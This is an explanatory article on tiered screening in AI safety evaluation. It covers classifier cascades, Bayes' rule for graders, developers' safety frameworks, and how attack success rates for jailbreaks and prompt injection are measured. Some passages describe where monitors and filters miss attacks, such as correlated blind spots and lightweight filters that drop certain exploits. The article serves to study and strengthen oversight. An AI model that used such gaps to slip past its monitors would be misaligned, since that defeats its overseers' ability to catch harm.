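# Presumptive Screens and Confirmatory Tests in AI Safety Evaluation

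## What are presumptive screens and confirmatory tests, and why use both?

A presumptive screen is a fast test that takes few resources and shows only whether a case needs a closer look. A confirmatory test takes more time and resources, ideally uses a different method, and determines whether the screen was right. The terms come from medicine and forensic science. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use the same arrangement but mostly call it tiers, stages or cascades. They apply it both to what a model writes and to the model as a whole.

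In a roadside drug test, a police officer drops a little white powder into a chemical reagent and watches for a color change. A change means only that an illegal drug may be present, which is the most a presumptive test can establish, according to Forensic Science Simplified's *Principles of Forensic Drug Chemistry*. To identify the powder, a laboratory chemist separates it into its compounds and compares each with reference material on the same instrument. A working group that the FBI formed to set standards for this work recommends color tests only alongside a confirmatory test, according to UNC School of Government teaching material for defense lawyers.

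OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's September model, describes a close AI counterpart. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation and checks only whether they touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If they do, they go to a slower reasoning model, which works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A student's homework on viruses could easily trigger the topic classifier, but this does no harm as long as the reasoning model then lets the answer through.

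### The accuracy terms and Bayes' rule

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous cases that a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe cases that it leaves unflagged. Neither depends on *prevalence*, the share of dangerous cases among all those tested, so prevalence has to be considered separately. Someone with a flagged case wants to know the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous. Machine-learning papers use "recall" for sensitivity, "precision" for PPV, "base rate" for prevalence, and "false positive rate" for one minus specificity.

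The PPV follows from the other three. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(dangerous | flagged) = P(dangerous and flagged) / P(flagged)

The top of the fraction is prevalence × sensitivity. The bottom has two parts, because a flag can arise in two ways: from a dangerous case that the test catches, or from a safe case that it flags by mistake. So

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

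This is Bayes' rule applied to a test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) gives the same formula for surveys of tropical disease.

This can also be written using the *likelihood ratio*, which makes chains of tests easier to follow. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or how many times as likely the test is to flag a dangerous case as a safe one. The odds of danger after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

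### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of conversations with a model, and 100 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. A *grader*, meaning a classifier or language model that labels another model's output, reads them all with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Human experts then read the transcripts it flags, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

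| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Grader leaves unflagged | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Experts confirm a flag | 85.5 | 9.9 | 95.4 |
| Experts clear a flag | 9.5 | 980.1 | 989.6 |

The grader catches 95% of the 100 harmful cases and wrongly flags just 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones, yet only 95 of its 1,085 flags are right, a PPV of 8.8%. Harmless cases are so much more common that the 990 false flags far outnumber the 95 correct ones.

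People often overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) recounts the standard example from breast cancer screening. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead.

After expert review, the PPV is 90%, since about 86 of the roughly 95 confirmed transcripts are harmful. This high PPV depends on the grader as well as the experts. If the experts had read all 10,000 transcripts without the grader, they would have confirmed 90 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones, for a PPV of 48%. The grader reduces the number of transcripts they read to 1,085, and harm is almost nine times as common in those as in the full set.

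At a prevalence of 1%, a test needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out for tools that predict rare violence. The grader's ratio is 9.5 and the experts' is 90, so neither test reaches that threshold by itself. Multiplied together, the two ratios come to 855.

The price is missed cases. A harmful transcript now has to get past two tests to count, and each loses some: the grader drops 5 and the experts drop another 9.5. Together the two stages catch 85.5% of the harmful transcripts, less than the grader alone (95%) or the experts alone (90%). Gass gives the general formulas for tests in series:

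Net sensitivity = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

Net specificity = specificity of A + (1 − specificity of A) × specificity of B

Here the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the combined specificity is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.999. Running both tests on every transcript and counting only those that fail both would produce the same two numbers, but it would take almost 9,000 more expert readings than running the tests in series.

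Measured data also show this trade-off. In *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations*, giving a second test to everyone who had tested positive raised specificity from 91.0% to 99.3% but lowered sensitivity from 49.9% to 39.9%. False alarms fell roughly thirteenfold, but one in ten of all cancers went from found to missed.

### How rare is harm in practice?

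A prevalence of 1% made the arithmetic easy, but published tests of AI monitors often use a much higher one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are AI systems that have begun to follow an attacker's instructions from a source such as a web page. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

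They then tried their own detectors at a 2% attack rate. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session (an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. Specificity therefore depends on the harmless cases as well as the test, and a figure from one set of transcripts may not hold for another.

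Real prevalence is hard to know and can be much lower than 2%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors on predicting unethical actions before a model takes them, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, but takes that number from the rate of malicious user requests because nothing closer was available. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 flags for seriously misaligned behavior, a rate of 0.063%. The monitor's top severity level had fired only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. Even if all 34 flags were correct and the monitor missed nothing, fewer than one in 150 of the example grader's flags on such traffic would be correct.

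### When both tests make the same mistake

The multiplication above assumes conditional independence, which means that among transcripts that really are harmless, the grader's verdict does not help predict what the experts will decide, and the same is true among those that really are harmful. This assumption is rarely exactly true, because a case that is misjudged by one test has a fair chance of being misjudged by another.

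Suppose a fifth of the 990 harmless transcripts that the grader flagged are thrillers with a convincing poisoner, and the experts wrongly confirm all of them. Those 198 false confirmations, plus about 8 from the other 792 transcripts, lower the PPV from 90% to 29%. The experts' specificity over all 9,900 harmless transcripts could still look acceptable, because their errors are concentrated among the transcripts the grader flags.

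*Agentic Security* (2026) studies this for AI tools that look for software flaws. With independent errors and a prevalence of 5%, a second judge raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57. The paper then has the judge copy a fraction of the first scorer's mistakes. As that fraction grows, the judge's likelihood ratio falls, reaching exactly 1 when the judge copies every mistake and so adds no information. The paper calls two prompts to one underlying model "one detector with extra latency."

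Shared blind spots among the harmful transcripts are harder to notice, because they can make the system look better. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the later one is more sensitive among cases that the earlier one flagged and less sensitive among cases that it passed. In the example, the experts can recognize 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 90 are among the 95 that the grader flagged. The two stages now catch 90% of the harmful transcripts, up from 85.5%. But the experts can't recognize the 5 that the grader missed either. If they reread the unflagged transcripts to check the grader, they will find no harmful ones, which would wrongly suggest that the grader misses nothing.

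The remedy is to use different kinds of tests. *Agentic Security* suggests using a model from another provider, another type of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the scorer's model cannot fake. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports training the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards." Anthropic combines a classifier that reads the conversation with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each catches things the other misses.

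It also helps to measure the whole chain, because multiplying the recall of its stages assumes that they err independently. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports end-to-end recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult set of examples, though these figures don't measure precision.

### Which mistakes each test can afford

A false alarm from a screen leads only to a review, whereas one from a confirmatory test can lead to a blocked answer, a banned account, or a delayed release. Misses matter more at the screen, because a case that the screen passes normally gets no further review. So people tend to set a screen for sensitivity and a confirmatory test for specificity. HIV testing follows this pattern, as Gass notes, with a highly sensitive test to find everyone who might have the infection and a highly specific one to confirm it. A later section discusses where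 to set the cutoff, which depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

There is also an arithmetical reason. When harm is rare, the PPV depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising the grader's sensitivity to 100% increases its PPV only from 8.8% to 9.2%, while raising its specificity from 90% to 99% instead increases the PPV to 49%. A trustworthy list of confirmed cases therefore requires high specificity.

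In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe settings of this kind for an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold of the first classifier, which uses less compute, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They set the second to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary user conversations. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. A flag from the first classifier triggers a second check, not a refusal, so the first could be wrong about most of that 10% without any user noticing.

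Some two-tier systems accept certain positives without confirming them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe classifies the cases it scores very high or very low, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones in between, about 8% of cases. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Because a high enough probe score is final, the design works only if the probe's most confident flags are its most reliable ones.

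Both designs let the inquiry end after a clear negative, because checking the negatives would take much more work per case found. In the example, the unflagged pile holds 8,915 transcripts, 5 of them harmful, so an expert would read nearly 1,800 for each harmful one. In the flagged pile the figure is about 11, so an evaluator with a limited budget would start there.

However good the confirmatory test is, the system cannot catch anything the screen fails to forward. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this effect for a model that finds pop-ups on web pages, with a cheaper detector in front to save money. When the detector forwarded 98.9% of pages, the system lost no pop-ups but saved almost no money. When it forwarded 46.7%, the system lost 31% of the pop-ups. The paper recommends dropping the screen for work where misses matter.

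A screen can also fail on one kind of case while doing well on the rest. *Escalate or Close* (2026) put several lightweight filters in front of Jev, a stronger model that looks for attacks on websites. Alone, Jev escalated 99% of path traversal attacks (attempts to reach files that a site does not mean to expose), a type held out of training. With a simple filter in front that matches short runs of text and forwards the top 20% of traffic, the system escalated 19% of them. With a rule-based filter, it escalated 97%. But on a set of recent exploits, the system with the same rule-based filter escalated only 29% of the attacks that bypass a login. The filter gave a score of zero to every request in most of these attacks, as it does with ordinary traffic, so it did not forward them to Jev.

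### Screening outputs and screening models

So far the things under test have mostly been outputs, such as transcripts, requests and agent sessions. Outputs come in large numbers. They form a population with a prevalence, and a developer can estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample.

Developers also screen whole models before release to find out whether they could, for example, help someone build a weapon. Here too, some tests take much less effort than others. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tests of what a model can produce, such as benchmarks with fixed questions, from tests of what people can do with it. The second group includes uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The explainer warns that both kinds of test are proxies. Nobody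 carries out a biological attack to test whether a model helps, so confirmation is never as conclusive as a chemist's comparison with a reference sample.

GPT-6 Astra went through both kinds of test for hacking ability. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated benchmark built from known flaws in a browser engine. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because those flaws could have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's experts also had it attack real, hardened software, supervising but giving no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had one that worked on the official release.

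When evaluators test a whole model, there is only one case, which is either dangerous or not, so prevalence has no obvious meaning. Bayes' rule instead uses a prior probability, which is how likely the evaluators think it is, before the test, that the model is dangerous. The table shows results for the same grader-like screen (95% sensitivity, 90% specificity) with three priors.

| Prior that the model is dangerous | After a positive screen | After a negative screen |
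|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% |

The formula is the same as before, but the inputs are much less certain. Evaluators have to argue for the prior, perhaps from how the previous model did and how much stronger the new one seems, and two sensible people's estimates may differ by a factor of ten. Sensitivity and specificity are even harder to estimate, because measuring them requires many models already known, by some better method, to be dangerous or safe. There are few such models, and many of them are closely related. A benchmark with a thousand questions does not help, because all the answers come from one model.

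Stopping after a negative screen is also harder to justify for a whole model than for a single transcript. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, a transcript that screened negative still had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being harmful, and a miss meant overlooking one bad transcript. If evaluators initially think a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, the same negative result leaves about a 1 in 20 chance that it is, and a miss means releasing a dangerous model to all its users.

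## How do AI developers and regulators divide testing into tiers?

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that sets out which tests a model gets and what the company must do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy in its 2024 sample used *capability thresholds*. These are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers have to infer from tests whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests range from automated question sets to laboratory work with volunteers.

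The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, describes a typical order of testing. A developer starts with a *relative capability assessment*, which compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop. If not, the developer can try a *bottleneck assessment*, which tests the model for a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. If no bottleneck seems to remain, a *threat simulation* may follow, in which novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. The developer can stop after a reassuring result at any stage, but a worrying result leads to the next stage or straight to safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers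 often run these assessments in parallel or repeat them.

That report is not binding. The actual commitments are in the individual frameworks, which differ on who can send a model for the costly confirmatory tests and whether anyone is required to do so.

### A screen with automatic consequences

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for companies whose models are well behind the best ones. A company using it can treat its model as safe to develop and release, with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as three conditions hold. The model must score below a set level on every listed general benchmark, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It must also score below a set level on benchmarks more closely related to dangerous capabilities, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols or finding software flaws. Finally, the developer must not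 have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

A model that scores above the threshold on any one benchmark moves on to the more expensive tier of testing. This rule makes the set of benchmarks more sensitive than any single one, but it also produces more false alarms. METR accepts these because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous ability. The best models of early 2024 already scored above METR's example thresholds, so a developer who copied them today would probably send most new models on to further testing.

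After a failure, a designated team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company that the stricter rules now apply. Evaluators then look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, and try to show that this model can't do them. They have to try as hard to get the model to succeed as a malicious person with a full copy of it might, for instance by training it further on the task or giving it better tools. An internal committee and an outside organization review the report and decide which capabilities they can rule out. For anything they can't rule out, the developer must put safeguards in place or halt development and release until it has them.

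So a positive screen has a fixed consequence, and the template has no provision for waiving it for a particular model. The company can change the benchmark levels, but a committee has to approve the change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company has to publish it. If every score stays low, the company publishes the scores with each release. It also consults the auditor every three to six months about how soon its models might cross a threshold.

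### Scalable evaluations and deep dives at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves much more to judgment. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that Version 2, from April 2025, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework defines two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches *High* needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical* needs them even during development.

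The cheap tier consists of *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous capability. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI runs all of these tests on every model the framework covers before releasing it. The expensive tier consists of *deep dives*, which can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior, laboratory studies by outside organizations, and anything else requested by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework.

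Staff compile the automated results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

A deep dive is therefore optional whatever the screen's result, even at the Critical level, where the Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion over when to request" one. OpenAI needs automated tests because it now releases models more often, and it describes deep dives as a periodic check on those tests, but it sets no interval for the deep dives. The group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board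 of directors can reverse that decision.

A less formal screen comes before the automated one. An incremental update or a smaller copy of an existing model falls under the framework only if its abilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly, so someone has to notice or suspect the rise before anyone runs the tests designed to detect it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, states that some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. A chemist would describe a roadside color test in much the same way. But a forensic laboratory confirms a positive result before drawing conclusions, whereas OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It took the same position in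 August 2026 on Astra, a model it had not yet released, when test scores and expert opinion left it unable to rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Applying safeguards before confirming that a model is dangerous makes sense when missing a danger would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. But a developer that does this for many models may not learn how many of them needed safeguards.

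### Screens that look for change

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses its screening tier mainly to decide whether an earlier full assessment still holds. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full *critical capability assessment* before its first release outside the company, regardless of screening results. The company's internal governance body can approve a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without this assessment. Google's main capability thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, cover severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds in some areas, called *tracked capability levels*, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

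Later versions of the same model go through a screen that works in steps:

1. When a new round of training ends, staff check for a material change in capability. They compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, looking at its origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. If it has gained important new abilities, they ask whether the gain could undermine the reasons for thinking the model's risk acceptable. To help answer this, they may run light-weight versions of the company's *early warning evaluations*, which test for specific dangers.
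3. If the gain could undermine those reasons, the new version needs another critical capability assessment. This centers on the full early warning evaluations, and Google adds other evidence, such as outside evaluations, as appropriate.

The lightweight tests in step 2 are shorter versions of the full ones in step 3, so both are likely to miss the same problems. The general benchmarks in step 1 are a different kind of test.

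Google also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each critical capability level. A model that crosses it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually centers on safeguards, but it may include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

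There is a good argument for letting Google loosen an alert threshold after a premature alarm. The threshold is a guess about how much warning the company will need, and if experts find that a model which tripped it is nowhere near dangerous, the guess was too cautious. If the threshold stayed in place, every later model would trip it and the alert would be uninformative. Google can also tighten its thresholds if progress speeds up. However, the company decides both whether an alarm was premature and where to set the new threshold, and the framework doesn't require any outside party to agree. If Google published a history of which thresholds moved and on what evidence, outsiders could judge whether a change corrected a mistake or merely suited the company.

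Anthropic used a similar comparison until early 2026. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a *preliminary assessment* determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a *comprehensive assessment*. A model qualified if it did better on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount equal to a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It also qualified if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If the model met neither criterion and the officer did not order an assessment, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary."

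The choice of comparison model matters because small updates can add up. Suppose each update increases effective compute 1.5-fold. If each were compared with its predecessor, none would reach the fourfold threshold. Compared with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, the third update has about 3.4 times that model's effective compute and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth triggers a new comprehensive assessment. Google's screen has the same protection.

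The six-month rule protected against a different failure, in which the automated tests missed a change in ability. Because the rule did not depend on a score, the more demanding tests would eventually be run anyway. Anthropic doubled the interval from three months in October 2024 after finding that the shorter one pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thorough testing and better methods, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

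In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even after a serious effort to bring out its abilities and with its safety training removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had shown this. If not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, strengthen its safeguards, and run a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

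### Assessment by calendar or by rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the division into preliminary and comprehensive assessments. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the company commits to a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models and some that only staff use. It gives the test results and safeguards for each model, along with Anthropic's reasons for considering the remaining risk justified, although similar models can share an analysis.

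Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that could pose much greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research. "Significantly more capable" replaces "notably more capable" and drops the fourfold figure, so Anthropic now judges for itself whether a model meets the threshold.

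The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve too. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request one in other cases.

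Even a public model with a low score must now go through the main risk assessment, because the next report has to cover it. But that report can come months after the model's release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

The EU goes further and requires the full assessment in advance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission. Providers who sign agree to run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at *trigger points* throughout a model's life. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute,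 a stage of development or an expansion of access. Each provider chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework. The light tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

Based on these results, reports of serious incidents, and monitoring of the model in use, the provider either deepens particular parts of its assessment or starts a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyzes each, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

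The provider must also complete this full process before it puts a model on the EU market, even if every light test was reassuring. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for the Code. So in the EU, OpenAI would still have to complete the full process even if its Safety Advisory Group decided to stop at the automated scores.

Two provisions reduce the work of assessment. A provider need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Also, as a speaker explains in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, a company that releases a large model and two smaller ones together can put most of its effort into showing that the large one is safe. It then has little left to do for the smaller ones if it protects them in a similar way. As in the relative capability assessment, a comparison with a model that has already had the expensive tests replaces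 testing the new one.

The provider, not the regulator, judges whether a risk is acceptable, and reports its actions to the Commission's AI Office. CSET stresses that providers must define their risk tiers and acceptance criteria beforehand, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near. METR's (2025) sample framework for the Code sets trigger points for both full and lighter evaluations.

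### What follows a negative screen

Suppose a developer slightly retrains a released model. The new version does a little better on biology questions but stays under every threshold, and the screen misses a dangerous new skill. OpenAI might not count the update as covered. Google could stop testing after its check for material change, as Anthropic would have done after its preliminary assessment under its earlier policy if six months had not yet passed. A company using METR's template would continue under the lighter rules. Under Anthropic's current policy, the next Risk Report would cover the new version, and in the EU a later trigger point might lead to another review. Monitoring after release could also reveal the skill, but people would already be using the model by then.

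Most of these schemes specify reports, people to notify, safeguards and sometimes deadlines after a positive result, but often include only a sentence allowing the company to proceed after a negative one. A developer could estimate how often its screen misses something by running the confirmatory tests on some of the models the screen cleared, but none of the company frameworks sets a rule for choosing those models or counting the misses.

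Some provisions would produce part of that evidence anyway. Google's full assessment of each new frontier model and the EU's assessment before market entry apply even to models with reassuring automated scores, so a developer could compare those scores with the assessment results. OpenAI's periodic deep dives would serve the same purpose if they had a schedule. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a developer may run an uplift study to check its assumptions about what holds attackers back, even when its framework does not call for one.

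| Scheme | Cheap tier | What triggers the costly tier | Who decides | After a positive screen | After a negative screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR template | Public benchmarks and a check on training data | Any one failure | Automatic; a committee and an outside body judge the later results | Full evaluation, then safeguards or a halt for whatever they cannot rule out | Development and release continue |
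| OpenAI, 2025 | Scalable evaluations | A request from the Safety Advisory Group | The group advises; the chief executive decides | Safeguards, a deep dive, or both | The group may recommend no further action |
| Google, 2026 | Check for material change; light-weight early warning evaluations | First outside release, or a gain that could undermine the earlier risk judgment | Internal governance body | Full critical capability assessment | The earlier assessment stands |
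| Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Preliminary assessment | Fourfold effective compute, six months, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's choice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Comprehensive assessment | No further testing |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No formal tier; a judgment about relative capability | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Separate published risk analysis | The next Risk Report covers the model |
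| EU Code, 2025 | Lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points | Market entry, or worrying test results or incidents | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | Deeper or full assessment | Full assessment still due before market entry |

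## How do automated screens work, and where do their errors come from?

Under most of these schemes, whether a model gets a confirmatory test depends at least partly on scores from a program or another model. The scores come from three kinds of test. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. Automated red-teaming uses one model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Auditing agents hold simulated conversations with a model and rate its conduct.

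For all these screens, a positive is a result that suggests danger, such as a high score on questions about pathogens or a successful attack. A false positive makes a safe model look dangerous, and a false negative makes a dangerous model look safe.

### Capability benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's output. The simplest rule is an answer key. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed on a ten-statement question about once in a thousand tries. But a model that judges nine of the ten statements correctly scores zero, the same as a model with no knowledge of the subject.

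An answer key can't score free text, so developers score written answers with a grader that has a list of points to look for. Hacking tests can instead require the model to obtain something, such as a secret string. In ExploitGym, an academic set of 869 challenges, each target computer holds a string generated for that run. The model has to run its own code on the target to read the string, and a model-based judge then checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Unfinished attacks get no credit. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate steps and pools five attempts, so a model that gets most of the way through an attack could do well there but score zero on ExploitGym.

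Even a perfect scoring rule covers only what the model did during the test. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers did not see. Evaluators call the effort to draw out these abilities *elicitation*, and weak elicitation leads to false negatives.

### Automated red-teaming

Early tests of harmful behavior also used fixed lists. HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 harmful requests in its test set and a classifier trained to label the answers. StrongREJECT, from the same year, added a grader that checks for real content, because many attacks that seemed to work had produced answers of little use. Automated red-teaming is meant to imitate real attackers, who don't keep to a list.

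*ADVERSA* (2026), a system for measuring how well a model's refusals hold up over a long conversation, uses the basic loop:

1. An attacker model writes a message designed to achieve a set goal.
2. The target model answers, with the whole conversation so far in view.
3. Several judge models separately score the answer on a five-point scale of compliance.

The attacker then writes its next message. It never sees the judges' scores, so it can't tailor its messages to them. Some other attack methods use a judge's score to guide their search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods may exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses.

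Developers now run such searches on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacker model that learned its methods through repeated practice, called self-play. It is especially good at prompt injection, planting instructions that divert a model from its task. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's refusals on many kinds of request.

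### What an attack success rate measures

Despite its name, the *attack success rate* usually gives the share of goals that the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this matters. A goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website. One evaluator makes a single attempt at each goal, while another makes hundreds and counts the goal as reached if any of them works. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

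1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 392, this comes to 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods. One had 392 answers per goal to choose from and scored 89%, while the other had one answer per goal and scored 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without any attack method, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times and achieved 83% of the goals. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had achieved 88%, though with a different grader.

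OpenAI reports attack success both per attempt and over a full budget of attempts. For GPT-Red, it divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the target. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, the target passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated that at least one of 15 prompt injections would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of cases. This figure doesn't determine how often a single attempt works, which would be about 0.6% if all the scenarios were equally hard, or 8.5% if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

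The grader's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. A safe model would then have a 14% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 15 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts. OpenAI notes that with a large attack budget, both the model and the grader have to withstand every attempt. So as the number of attempts grows, false positives may account for more of a high attack success rate.

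Even with one attempt per goal, grader errors distort the rate:

Expected attack success rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet on average it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system's answers, and 90% and 70% on the second's. Something similar happened with an older version of Claude. Two different graders often misclassified its particular style of safe answer as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

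The list of goals can also inflate the rate. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones counts as unsafe, which is a false positive even if the grader works as designed.

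### Auditing agents

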